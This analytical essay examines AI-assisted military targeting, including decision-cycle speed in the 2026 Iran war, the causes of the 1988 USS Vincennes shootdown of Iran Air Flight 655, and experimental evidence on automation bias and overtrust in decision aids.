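
US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but gives no source for the earlier figure. In Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, describes the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

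Neither comparison measures the decision cycle. The number of targets hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, and on how many targets the staff had prepared before the war. The number also doesn't show whether anyone rushed. One thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but seven review teams working around the clock could spend ten minutes on each target.

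Cooper was more direct about time in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, saying that AI can cut processes that take hours or even days to seconds. He didn't specify which processes, but CSET also quotes him as saying that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, so he presumably meant the work before those decisions. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on press reports, write that information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders now reaches them in minutes. Both accounts concern finding and merging information, the part of the cycle that took 30 minutes in the example.

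There is good reason to think this part has become much faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same analysts could do about 33 times as much analysis. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that staff previously moved targets by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS, which reports both remarks, also cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Keeping pace would therefore take about 31,000 analysts, more than any armed force would have employed for the task. Without software, much of this material would not have been searched at all, so the main effect there is that more of it gets seen, not that the work gets done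 faster.

CSIS also repeats an unnamed official's claim, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that language models make targeting five times faster on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, these gains would cut a 60-minute cycle to 72 seconds, so the official must have been referring to a smaller part of the work.

*AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) describes software used in the Iran war to speed up a step that had involved people reviewing information. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, says that nine crew members used AI "bots" to convert data to a lower security classification and put it in aircraft cockpits within two or three seconds. If that conversion used to be what delayed a warning, the pilot now learns of a threat much sooner. A warning also needs fewer checks than a strike,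 since a pilot who turns away from a false threat loses only some time and fuel. Conley says that unpublished data show the tool saved many aircraft over 60 days. Claims about outcomes are rare in this field, but nobody outside the command can test this one.

There is less evidence on timing from Ukraine. Kahn and colleagues name three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield data and offer recommendations, but give no times for any of them.

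### Whether a faster cycle is an advantage

Boyd's loop rests on the military argument for tempo, that the faster side keeps its opponent reacting late to events. The Jerusalem Post reported that Cooper made this argument during the Iran war, saying AI helped leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

The argument for a shorter decision cycle is strongest when the target moves. Suppose a mobile launcher stays in one place for 40 minutes after a satellite spots it. A 31-minute cycle is fast enough to hit it, but a 60-minute cycle is not. If the launcher leaves after 20 minutes, both cycles are too slow. If the target is a bunker, both are fast enough, and the 29 minutes saved only give the force a chance to attack more bunkers. The advantage also depends on how fast the opponent is. Kahn and colleagues note that China and Russia are experimenting with the same kind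 of software. If both sides halve their cycles, neither gains on the other, and both have less time to correct a mistake.

A faster decision cycle helps only if the information is correct. At Uruzgan the drone crew mistakenly believed for hours that it was watching fighters. A faster cycle would have brought the helicopters sooner, and the chief screener's message that the convoy was leaving might have arrived after the attack. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, accepts that AI can speed up operations and reduce the burden on staff. But he warns against relying too heavily on what can be counted, citing Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who measured progress in Vietnam by the number of enemy dead. A tally of targets struck per day has the same flaw, because it includes wrong targets as well as right ones.

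Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still divide an alliance or turn a community against the troops who depend on its help, and no fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise. Summers thinks that oversight designed for human speed can't work at machine speed in its present form, and that governments should redesign it and decide now which judgements stay with people. The sixty-minute example gives him some support, because it shows that a redesign can save time without hurrying anyone. Running the review and the legal checks side by side would cut the cycle from 31 minutes to 21 and still leave ten minutes for each, as long as there were enough people to do both.

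Faster information may also fail to speed up decisions because commanders ask for more of it. An officer often has to decide without another look at a site if it means waiting a day for a satellite, but a ten-minute wait is easy to justify, especially for an officer who will have to answer for the strike. Three such requests would bring the 31-minute cycle back to 61 minutes. They are worthwhile if the answers could change the decision, but otherwise they may not help much. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, for example, people with nine reports per target were no quicker than people with one.

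A commander could also spend the saved time on review. If all 29 minutes went to it, the cycle would still take an hour, but the reviewers would have 39 minutes for each target instead of 10.

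## Why did the Vincennes crew misread data that its computers had right?

On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, the computers aboard USS Vincennes recorded Iran Air Flight 655 climbing steadily from take-off until two of the ship's missiles hit it. But seconds before firing, Captain Will Rogers heard that it was descending towards his ship. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. About four minutes before Rogers fired, a crew member had identified the plane as an F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran flew. The airliner had answered none of the ship's radio warnings.

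Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Technicians recovered the ship's data tapes, so Fogarty could compare the computers' second-by-second data with what the crew remembered. However, the tapes don't show what the captain and his closest advisers did at their own consoles, and the list of recorded voice circuits doesn't include the internal one that carried the reports of a descent. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added reviews in which they disagreed about how much the errors mattered.

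For most of the flight the crew read the altitude correctly. In recorded radio warnings, operators gave it as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet as the aircraft closed from 40 nautical miles to 20. Fogarty concluded that the ranges and altitudes Rogers heard were accurate until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, some 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. An explanation therefore has to account for both the F-14 label and the late reports of a descent, which were separate mistakes.

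### Expectation

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously alters or discards information that doesn't fit. A night watchman who is certain a burglar is in the building may hear a dripping tap as footsteps.

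The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier, US commanders had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown from the same airfield during fighting in April. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew that learned from those challenges would expect a suspicious aircraft from Iran to be military, although at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July.

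After the ship's identification supervisor announced an F-14, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, had no doubt that the aircraft was one. He interrogated its transponder again and got only a code of a type that civilian aircraft also use, but he didn't change his mind. Crist names him as the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending. He broke into the command circuit at every pause so that the officers wouldn't forget the aircraft, and towards the end he was reportedly shouting.

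Expectation explains fairly well why nobody withdrew the F-14 label, but it explains less well why the crew mistakenly reported a descent. They had believed the aircraft was an F-14 for more than three minutes while reading out a rising altitude, so the belief didn't depend on a descent. Contrary evidence also reached the captain. When one officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

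Fogarty offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator either reported only the range, which his listeners took for the altitude, or swapped the two numbers on his read-out. The figures fit this well. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, though it was really at about 12,950 feet. Crist gives the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly what a listener would infer from hearing ranges of "eleven, ten, nine" miles as thousands of feet. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes an ordinary slip at least as plausible as an unconscious distortion. Expectation would then explain why nobody questioned the slip.

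*Tragedy Without Blame*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from August 1988, argued that some of the men "saw what they expected to see". It pointed out that at least one nearby American ship had interpreted the same data correctly. On that ship, the frigate USS Sides, some of the crew judged the aircraft to be a civilian flight and the captain saw no threat. But Sides wasn't fighting gunboats, and the aircraft wasn't flying towards it. The captain's reasons also included the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so he may have dismissed the threat without realising that the aircraft was an airliner.

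### What the displays showed

Each operator's console had a small read-out that showed the selected aircraft's altitude as a number, along with its course, speed, range and transponder codes. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists no rate of climb for this read-out, and no arrow to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To tell which, an operator had to compare the new altitude with an earlier one from memory. Just before the launch the airliner was climbing about 26 feet a second, so readings five seconds apart might have been 12,400 and 12,530 feet.

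The crew's memories of those numbers were poor:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the computers | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 miles | 4,000 ft | 9,800 ft |
| 25 miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 miles | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

The mistaken altitudes were too high at long range and too low at short range, so together they made a climb look like a descent. One operator gave both figures, 12,000 feet at 25 miles and 7,800 feet at 10 miles. He may have misread the display at the time, or his memory may have changed after he learned what had happened. Fogarty traced another man's memory of 7,800 feet to the wrecked airliner falling through that altitude.

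The four large screens in front of the captain and his advisers couldn't show live altitude. They showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, along with a label of up to 24 characters that an operator could type. An operator labelled this aircraft as an F-14. The screens therefore showed the crew's mistaken conclusion but not the altitude, which might have made someone doubt it.

They also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the air corridor was 20 miles wide. The airliner was three or four miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers thought this suspicious because other airliners had kept to the centre line. A shaded band would have shown that the aircraft was inside the corridor. Crowe considered the point minor, since an attacker might use a corridor as cover.

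The F-14 label came from a separate panel, which the identification supervisor used to interrogate transponders. The panel accepted replies only from a chosen area, called a gate, which he had to move by hand. He selected the airliner as it left the runway, then left the gate near the airport for almost 90 seconds, long enough for an aircraft at 300 knots to cover seven or eight miles. The panel then showed a code in Mode II, a military mode, that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and that a layer of air that traps radio waves had carried it unusually far. He never established which aircraft sent it. Time magazine objected to an early leak that blamed a C-130 transport, because a C-130's signal differs from an F-14's.

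The ship's main computer also matched transponder codes to tracks, automatically, and it never attached the military code to the airliner.

### The reused track number

Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, and Sides gave it 4131. The computers matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester transmitted 4474 over the shared data link as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could have called up the wrong aircraft's speed and altitude.

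Fogarty rejected this explanation because the data link never assigned 4131 to two aircraft at once. That rules out a mix-up in the computers, though somebody could still have mixed up the aircraft in memory. The tapes show that a console operator selected 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, and the computer gave its speed as 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, when its true speed was about 380. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up, but a single reading doesn't show that the other aircraft was descending, and the log doesn't show that the operator passed the figure on.

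In her Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) statistically compared the crew's recollections with the computer data. She agreed with Rogers, who blamed a track-number problem and the presence of a second aircraft, and concluded that the crew had failed to tell the two aircraft apart. But she relied on unclassified documents and interviews with Rogers, who had a personal interest in the answer, and a correlation between memories and recorded data can't show which number anyone typed. The track-number theory is therefore possible but unproven. A simpler possible explanation is that somebody confused range with altitude.

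### Stress and divided attention

The crew was under strain. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the control room. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. Crist estimates that he had less than a minute of that time to actually make the decision.

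The tapes contain some evidence of strain that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. One operator pressed the button requesting radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons. But that officer was new to the job, so inexperience may explain his mistakes just as well as stress.

Stress can make a person misread a number, but it doesn't explain why several people made the same mistake. Suppose stress gave each of four people a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a climb for a descent. If they read their displays independently, the chance of all four making the mistake would be one in 10,000. One person's report much more likely influenced the others. Crowe noted that three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but that they may not have reached it independently.

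Dotterway also considered stress less important than the investigation did. She blamed a lack of negative feedback, meaning information that corrects a system when it drifts off course. On Vincennes, a second person reading the altitude aloud from another console could have provided it. A Los Angeles Times editorial objected to the stress explanation on practical grounds, arguing that if well-trained sailors distort data in combat, the Navy can't call the system effective until it has done a lot of remedial work.

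There is stronger evidence that the crew's attention was divided than that their reading of the data was distorted. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Rogers kept his display and cursor on the gunboats and relied on what his air-warfare adviser told him. The air picture itself was fairly simple, and the overload came from having to deal with an air threat during a gun battle. When the airliner took off, the computers held only one other aircraft labelled as an assumed enemy, a patrol plane more than 60 miles away.

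### Who was supposed to check?

Rogers had changed how the control room was usually organised for the Gulf. He put his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him as an adviser, but also had him report by radio to the regional commander about both the gunboats and the aircraft. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who would normally have assessed air threats, became largely a console operator, and an inexperienced officer filled the post that day. The tactical information coordinator thought this officer weak and began to take the lead. A petty officer's report could now go through the adviser to Rogers without anyone checking it.

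Rogers commanded "by negation", meaning that his subordinates carried on unless he stopped them. He left the console read-outs to operators who, he said, were better trained to read them. The adviser's console showed the correct altitude, but Crist found that the adviser did not try to confirm the reports. The adviser later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

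Dotterway says crew members joined an internal circuit that the ship had reserved for a few coordinators, which caused static and made voices faint. The crew had to switch between two circuits during the action. Over such a poor connection, a number spoken without the word "range" or "altitude" would have been easy to misunderstand.

Training had prepared the crew for a different problem. In an exercise in the Philippines that May, the Vincennes crew picked out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic, and Dotterway treats this as a success. But they relied mainly on Mode IV, an encrypted reply that identifies friendly aircraft and can't distinguish an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner. Because the ship deployed in a hurry, the crew also missed two exercises designed for the Gulf. Fogarty recommended that future exercises include target drones that fly like airliners.

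Two outside checks also failed. The identification supervisor looked for the aircraft in a timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The regional commander in Bahrain approved the engagement provided that the Vincennes crew warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link and could judge only from the crew's reports.

The organisation of the control room explains why a late and mistaken report reached the captain unchecked, but not how the mistake began. The best-supported explanation is that someone confused range with altitude.

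### Automation bias or algorithm aversion?

Aegis did not give the crew a correct identification to reject. Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress, and they present the shootdown as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They cite an earlier publication whose lead author was Kahn. The U.S. Department of Defense report contains no such identification. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to make that decision. The computers held the aircraft's position, speed and rising altitude, and a code in Mode III, which both military and civilian aircraft use. An operator had entered its identity as "unknown assumed enemy" because standing orders applied that label to every track from Iran.

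A weaker version of the claim has some support. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data, and the adviser admitted to trusting people over data. But this wasn't algorithm aversion, because the adviser accepted his colleague's report without weighing it against the displayed altitude. Crist criticized him for not checking the display.

The opposite reading is automation bias, meaning that the crew trusted a wrong link that a machine had made between a code and a track. This fits the F-14 label better. The military code appeared once, or perhaps twice, and the crew gave it more weight than the later interrogations that returned only Mode III. But the identification supervisor made the link, not a machine. The main computer kept the code and the track apart, and he joined them because the code appeared on his panel while he had the airliner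 selected. The reply may well have been genuine, but little on the panel showed that it came from somewhere else.

Automation bias is more plausible for people who saw the label later. Once "F-14" was on the large screen, one man's inference looked much like the system's own finding. Crowe initially mistook the crew's errors for the computer's output. Time reported that, shortly after the shootdown, he told the public that Aegis had tracked a descending aircraft at 7,500 feet. When leaks from the investigation shifted the blame to the operators, some people in Washington suspected that someone was trying to protect Aegis from criticism.

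These readings suggest opposite remedies. If the problem was algorithm aversion, crews should learn to trust their systems more, and if it was automation bias, they should learn to trust them less. Neither remedy fits well, because the large screen wrongly identified the aircraft as an F-14 while the consoles showed its correct altitude. The crew needed to distinguish what the sensors had measured, such as the altitude, from what somebody had concluded, such as the aircraft's type. A display could help by marking which items an operator had typed in.

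### Which change might have prevented the shootdown?

The best candidate for a fix is a gate that automatically follows the selected aircraft, which Fogarty asked the Navy to investigate. With it, the supervisor would probably have seen only the airliner's Mode III code, and so had no reason to announce an F-14. The tactical information coordinator would have been less certain of an attack, and Rogers would have had to ask permission to fire at an unidentified aircraft.

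Crowe disagreed. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could also send a civilian code or none at all. The objection is serious because the aircraft was still approaching in silence during a gun battle. But Rogers had received permission to fire at 20 miles and then held off, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. With less evidence of a fighter, he would probably have waited longer or taken the suggestion of a commercial flight more seriously.

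Crowe proposed showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. This would have contradicted the final reports where both Rogers and his adviser could see it. It might not have stopped the launch, because the F-14 label would have remained and Rogers said that altitude was only one of many pieces of information. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because a climbing aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. Never reusing track numbers would have helped only if Dotterway and Rogers are right about the second aircraft.

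A more accurate radar would have changed nothing, because the altitude was already correct. Adding another altitude figure to the consoles would not have helped either, since the adviser already had one in front of him. A filter that hid less important tracks would probably also have failed, because any sensible ranking would have given high priority to an unidentified aircraft flying straight at the ship. The computers had marked the airliner as tactically significant within two minutes of detecting it.

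## When do people follow a machine that is wrong?

The shootdown of Flight 655 is a poor test of trust in machines because the computers never gave the crew an identification to accept or reject. Laboratory researchers can decide in advance when an aid will be wrong, give people another way to find the right answer, and count how often they use it.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), was the first to compare people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when the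 aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, it gave no message for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the monitor gave no message (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
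| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The omission errors are the clearer result, because both groups faced the same six events and only one group had a monitor to rely on. The 65% figure has no baseline for comparison, because the other group received no wrong instructions.

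The monitor still improved the students' overall score. It raised accuracy from 82% to 94% on ordinary events, but cut it from 99% to 47% on the 12 events where the monitor failed. The gains and losses would cancel out if the monitor failed on about 20% of events, assuming that people kept relying on it as before and that all mistakes were equally serious, which is not true when weapons are involved.

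Following the machine is sometimes the right policy. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. She also argues that having a person supervise a machine doesn't by itself make the machine safe. Her argument is supported by the students in Skitka's study, who had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

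Experienced pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire that they could check, but virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

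### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that the aid offers a shortcut. Reading a message takes one glance, while checking it takes a second glance and interrupts whatever else the person is doing. But the students didn't seem to use the effort they saved. Those with the monitor followed the target with the joystick no better than those without it, and they rated the work as equally difficult.

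Another explanation is that people watch less closely when an aid is usually right, and to some extent this is reasonable, because silence from a good alarm is evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose an alarm detects 94% of approaching drones and never sounds falsely, and that a drone approaches a base in one hour out of 50. If the alarm stays silent for an hour, the chance that a drone has come anyway is:

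(0.02 × 0.06) / (0.02 × 0.06 + 0.98) ≈ 0.12%

A guard who searched the sky every hour that the alarm stayed silent would find a drone about once in 800 searches. Few guards would keep searching, and they would be right to stop if a missed drone did little damage. But if the drones were quieter and the alarm detected only half of them, the chance of finding one in a silent hour would rise to about 1%, and the guard would not know it had risen.

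People may also feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine. Psychologists had already found this effect, called social loafing, in human groups. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. In her own experiment, students who felt that the monitor let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match) and missed more events (0.44). But she asked them about this afterwards, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about.

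Skitka found that students working in pairs were no more vigilant than students working alone. The experiment had 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Across both groups, people missed an average of 1.85 out of six events and followed 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. The second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the result applies mainly to partners who have other work to do, as most people in a ship's control room do.

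Overrating the aid doesn't seem to be the main cause. The students thought the monitor announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, according to Skitka's table of correlations, although she states the opposite in her discussion of the results. So distrust probably helps, but people can distrust an aid and still follow it. Aviation Today suggests self-doubt as a reason. A pilot who hasn't been watching closely may assume that he has missed something, not that the computer has failed.

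It is also hard to find out afterwards whether somebody checked. In a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some wrongly remembered seeing signs they had expected. The Vincennes crew's memories of altitude were similarly unreliable. In the pilot study, making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may do both.

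### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

Skitka's monitor gave people instructions. A system that only supplies information leaves more of the work to the person, which might make its mistakes easier to catch. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people played an officer choosing which targets to engage and with which units. One version of the aid organised the information they needed, and three others recommended a choice, to varying degrees.

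All the aids saved time when they were right. When a generally reliable aid made a mistake, people's accuracy fell further if it had recommended an action than if it had only informed them. An aid that recommends an action has already compared the options, but a person given only information has to compare them and may notice that something doesn't fit. With less reliable aids, mistakes in the information also did harm, because even a careful comparison leads to a wrong choice if the distances are wrong.

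This study is small, but it is relevant to whether a system is safer because it "only" filters. Filtering counts as informing, which did less harm in the experiment as long as the information was mostly good. That protection depends on the person using the underlying data, which a filter may have removed. An identity label such as "F-14" also counts as information, although during a fight it works much like a recommendation to fire.

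Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found a similar pattern among air traffic controllers, who look for conflicts (aircraft on converging paths). A reliable aid helped them detect conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand, but an imperfect one made them significantly worse at it. An aid that missed conflicts seemed to hurt their performance more than one that raised false alarms, though the difference was too small to be sure of.

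### Why a better aid can hide more of its mistakes

Making an aid more accurate reduces its mistakes but can also reduce the share of them that people catch. Someone whose aid is wrong once in ten times is regularly reminded to check it, while someone whose aid is wrong once in 50 times may go a whole shift without a reason to doubt it. Controllers in Rovira and Parasuraman's study felt less confident about working without the aid when it was reliable than when it was imperfect, so a reliable aid may also make people less willing to overrule it.

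How much harm results depends on two numbers, the share of outputs that are wrong and the share of those that people fail to notice:

unnoticed mistakes = wrong outputs × share that people miss

| Aid (imaginary figures) | Wrong outputs per 100 | Share that people miss | Unnoticed mistakes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Slightly better | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Much better | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |

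The slightly better aid makes things worse because people relax more than its improvement justifies. The much better aid is safer overall, and would be even if nobody caught any of its mistakes, but people miss most of the mistakes it makes. This effect is often called a paradox of reliability, and it is a reason to measure people and aid together, but not to prefer bad aids. It becomes more serious if a headquarters uses a better aid to handle more cases. With 1,000 decisions a day instead of 100, the aid in the last row would produce 16 unnoticed mistakes a day.

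Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, quoting a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. But the quoted passage compares constantly accurate automation with automation that varied between high and low accuracy. This suggests that people stay alert when an aid's performance changes, but it doesn't show that they are more alert with an aid that is steadily worse.

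### Advice that nobody can check

Skitka's students could have checked the gauges, but military staff often have nothing equivalent to check, for instance when a drone has passed over a village and the only record is a few blurred images. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, designed a task with that kind of uncertainty. Participants saw a series of eight aerial images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

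The robot's opinion was random and agreed with the participant's half the time. Participants never learned which answers were right.

| | First experiment (135 people, in person) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
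| Final answers that were right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot objects to their answers at random, 72% of its objections will be wrong. People who change their answers in response will usually give up a right one.

In the first experiment, people defended their right answers better than their wrong ones. They gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, assuming that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% and 62%, which is hard to reconcile with Holbrook and colleagues' statement that people in that experiment were also less likely to abandon right answers.

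It is less clear that the participants were foolish. Those who changed their answers in the first experiment had been only 49% confident in them on average, and in the second experiment people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is sensible to defer to a better judge when you are close to guessing. The robot's frequent disagreement could have made them suspicious, but it was weak evidence, because a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with them in about four rounds out of 12, and the random one disagreed in about six. The study therefore shows how much weight people give to an adviser with no track record, whereas Skitka's shows people failing to use evidence that would have settled the matter.

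Holbrook and colleagues also found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, which the researchers take as a sign of trust in its competence and not mere deference to authority. But they collected the ratings after the task, when participants who had repeatedly followed the robot's advice had a motive to think it intelligent. The robot's appearance mattered little. People changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed text, and in 67.9% with a talking humanoid.

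Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating it with trained personnel.

### Nine thousand adults and a silhouette

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a preprint of a paper published in 2024, reports the largest experiment on the subject. It surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They learned to recognise the aircraft by wing and tail shape, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten more. After each answer, most received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could then keep their answer or switch. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

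People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were most likely to follow a well-trained human, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human. When the advice came from AI, people who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how people's background in AI affected whether they switched their answers on AI advice. They measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete novices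 distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

The figures support the shape of the curve better than they support this interpretation. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the aid well, so switching alone doesn't show automation bias. Someone who never switched would make no commission errors but would also never correct a mistake. The share of consequential switches that were improvements is a more useful measure. Among people who had done poorly in practice, it rose from about 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most, so background seems to go with better judgement in that group. But few people were near the top of the index: three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

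A further problem is that many participants could barely do the task. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have produced 2.5. People who are only guessing give up little when they change their answer because a machine disagrees.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to wrong advice from the AI, using only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer.

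Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The paper also gives higher rates from a statistical model, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These are higher mainly because they leave out the trials where the advice was right, about half the total, in which nobody could follow wrong advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
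| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice, if exactly half | 258 | 796 |
| As a share of those rounds | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Model's estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The small remaining gap arises because the model adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, and omits people who skipped some questions. The higher figures are the better guide to what happens when a machine is wrong. The cadets made only 20 errors, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%.

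Kahn and colleagues also report rates of "algorithm aversion", or rejecting right advice, of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The totals used to calculate these rates almost certainly include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. The 702 civilians played 3,510 easy rounds in total, and four out of every nine rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,560. The published total of 1,592 is so close that it must cover all the rounds with advice. The advice was right in about 796 of them, and the paper counts 718 cases of aversion, which would mean that civilians rejected right advice 90% of the time and cadets 89%.

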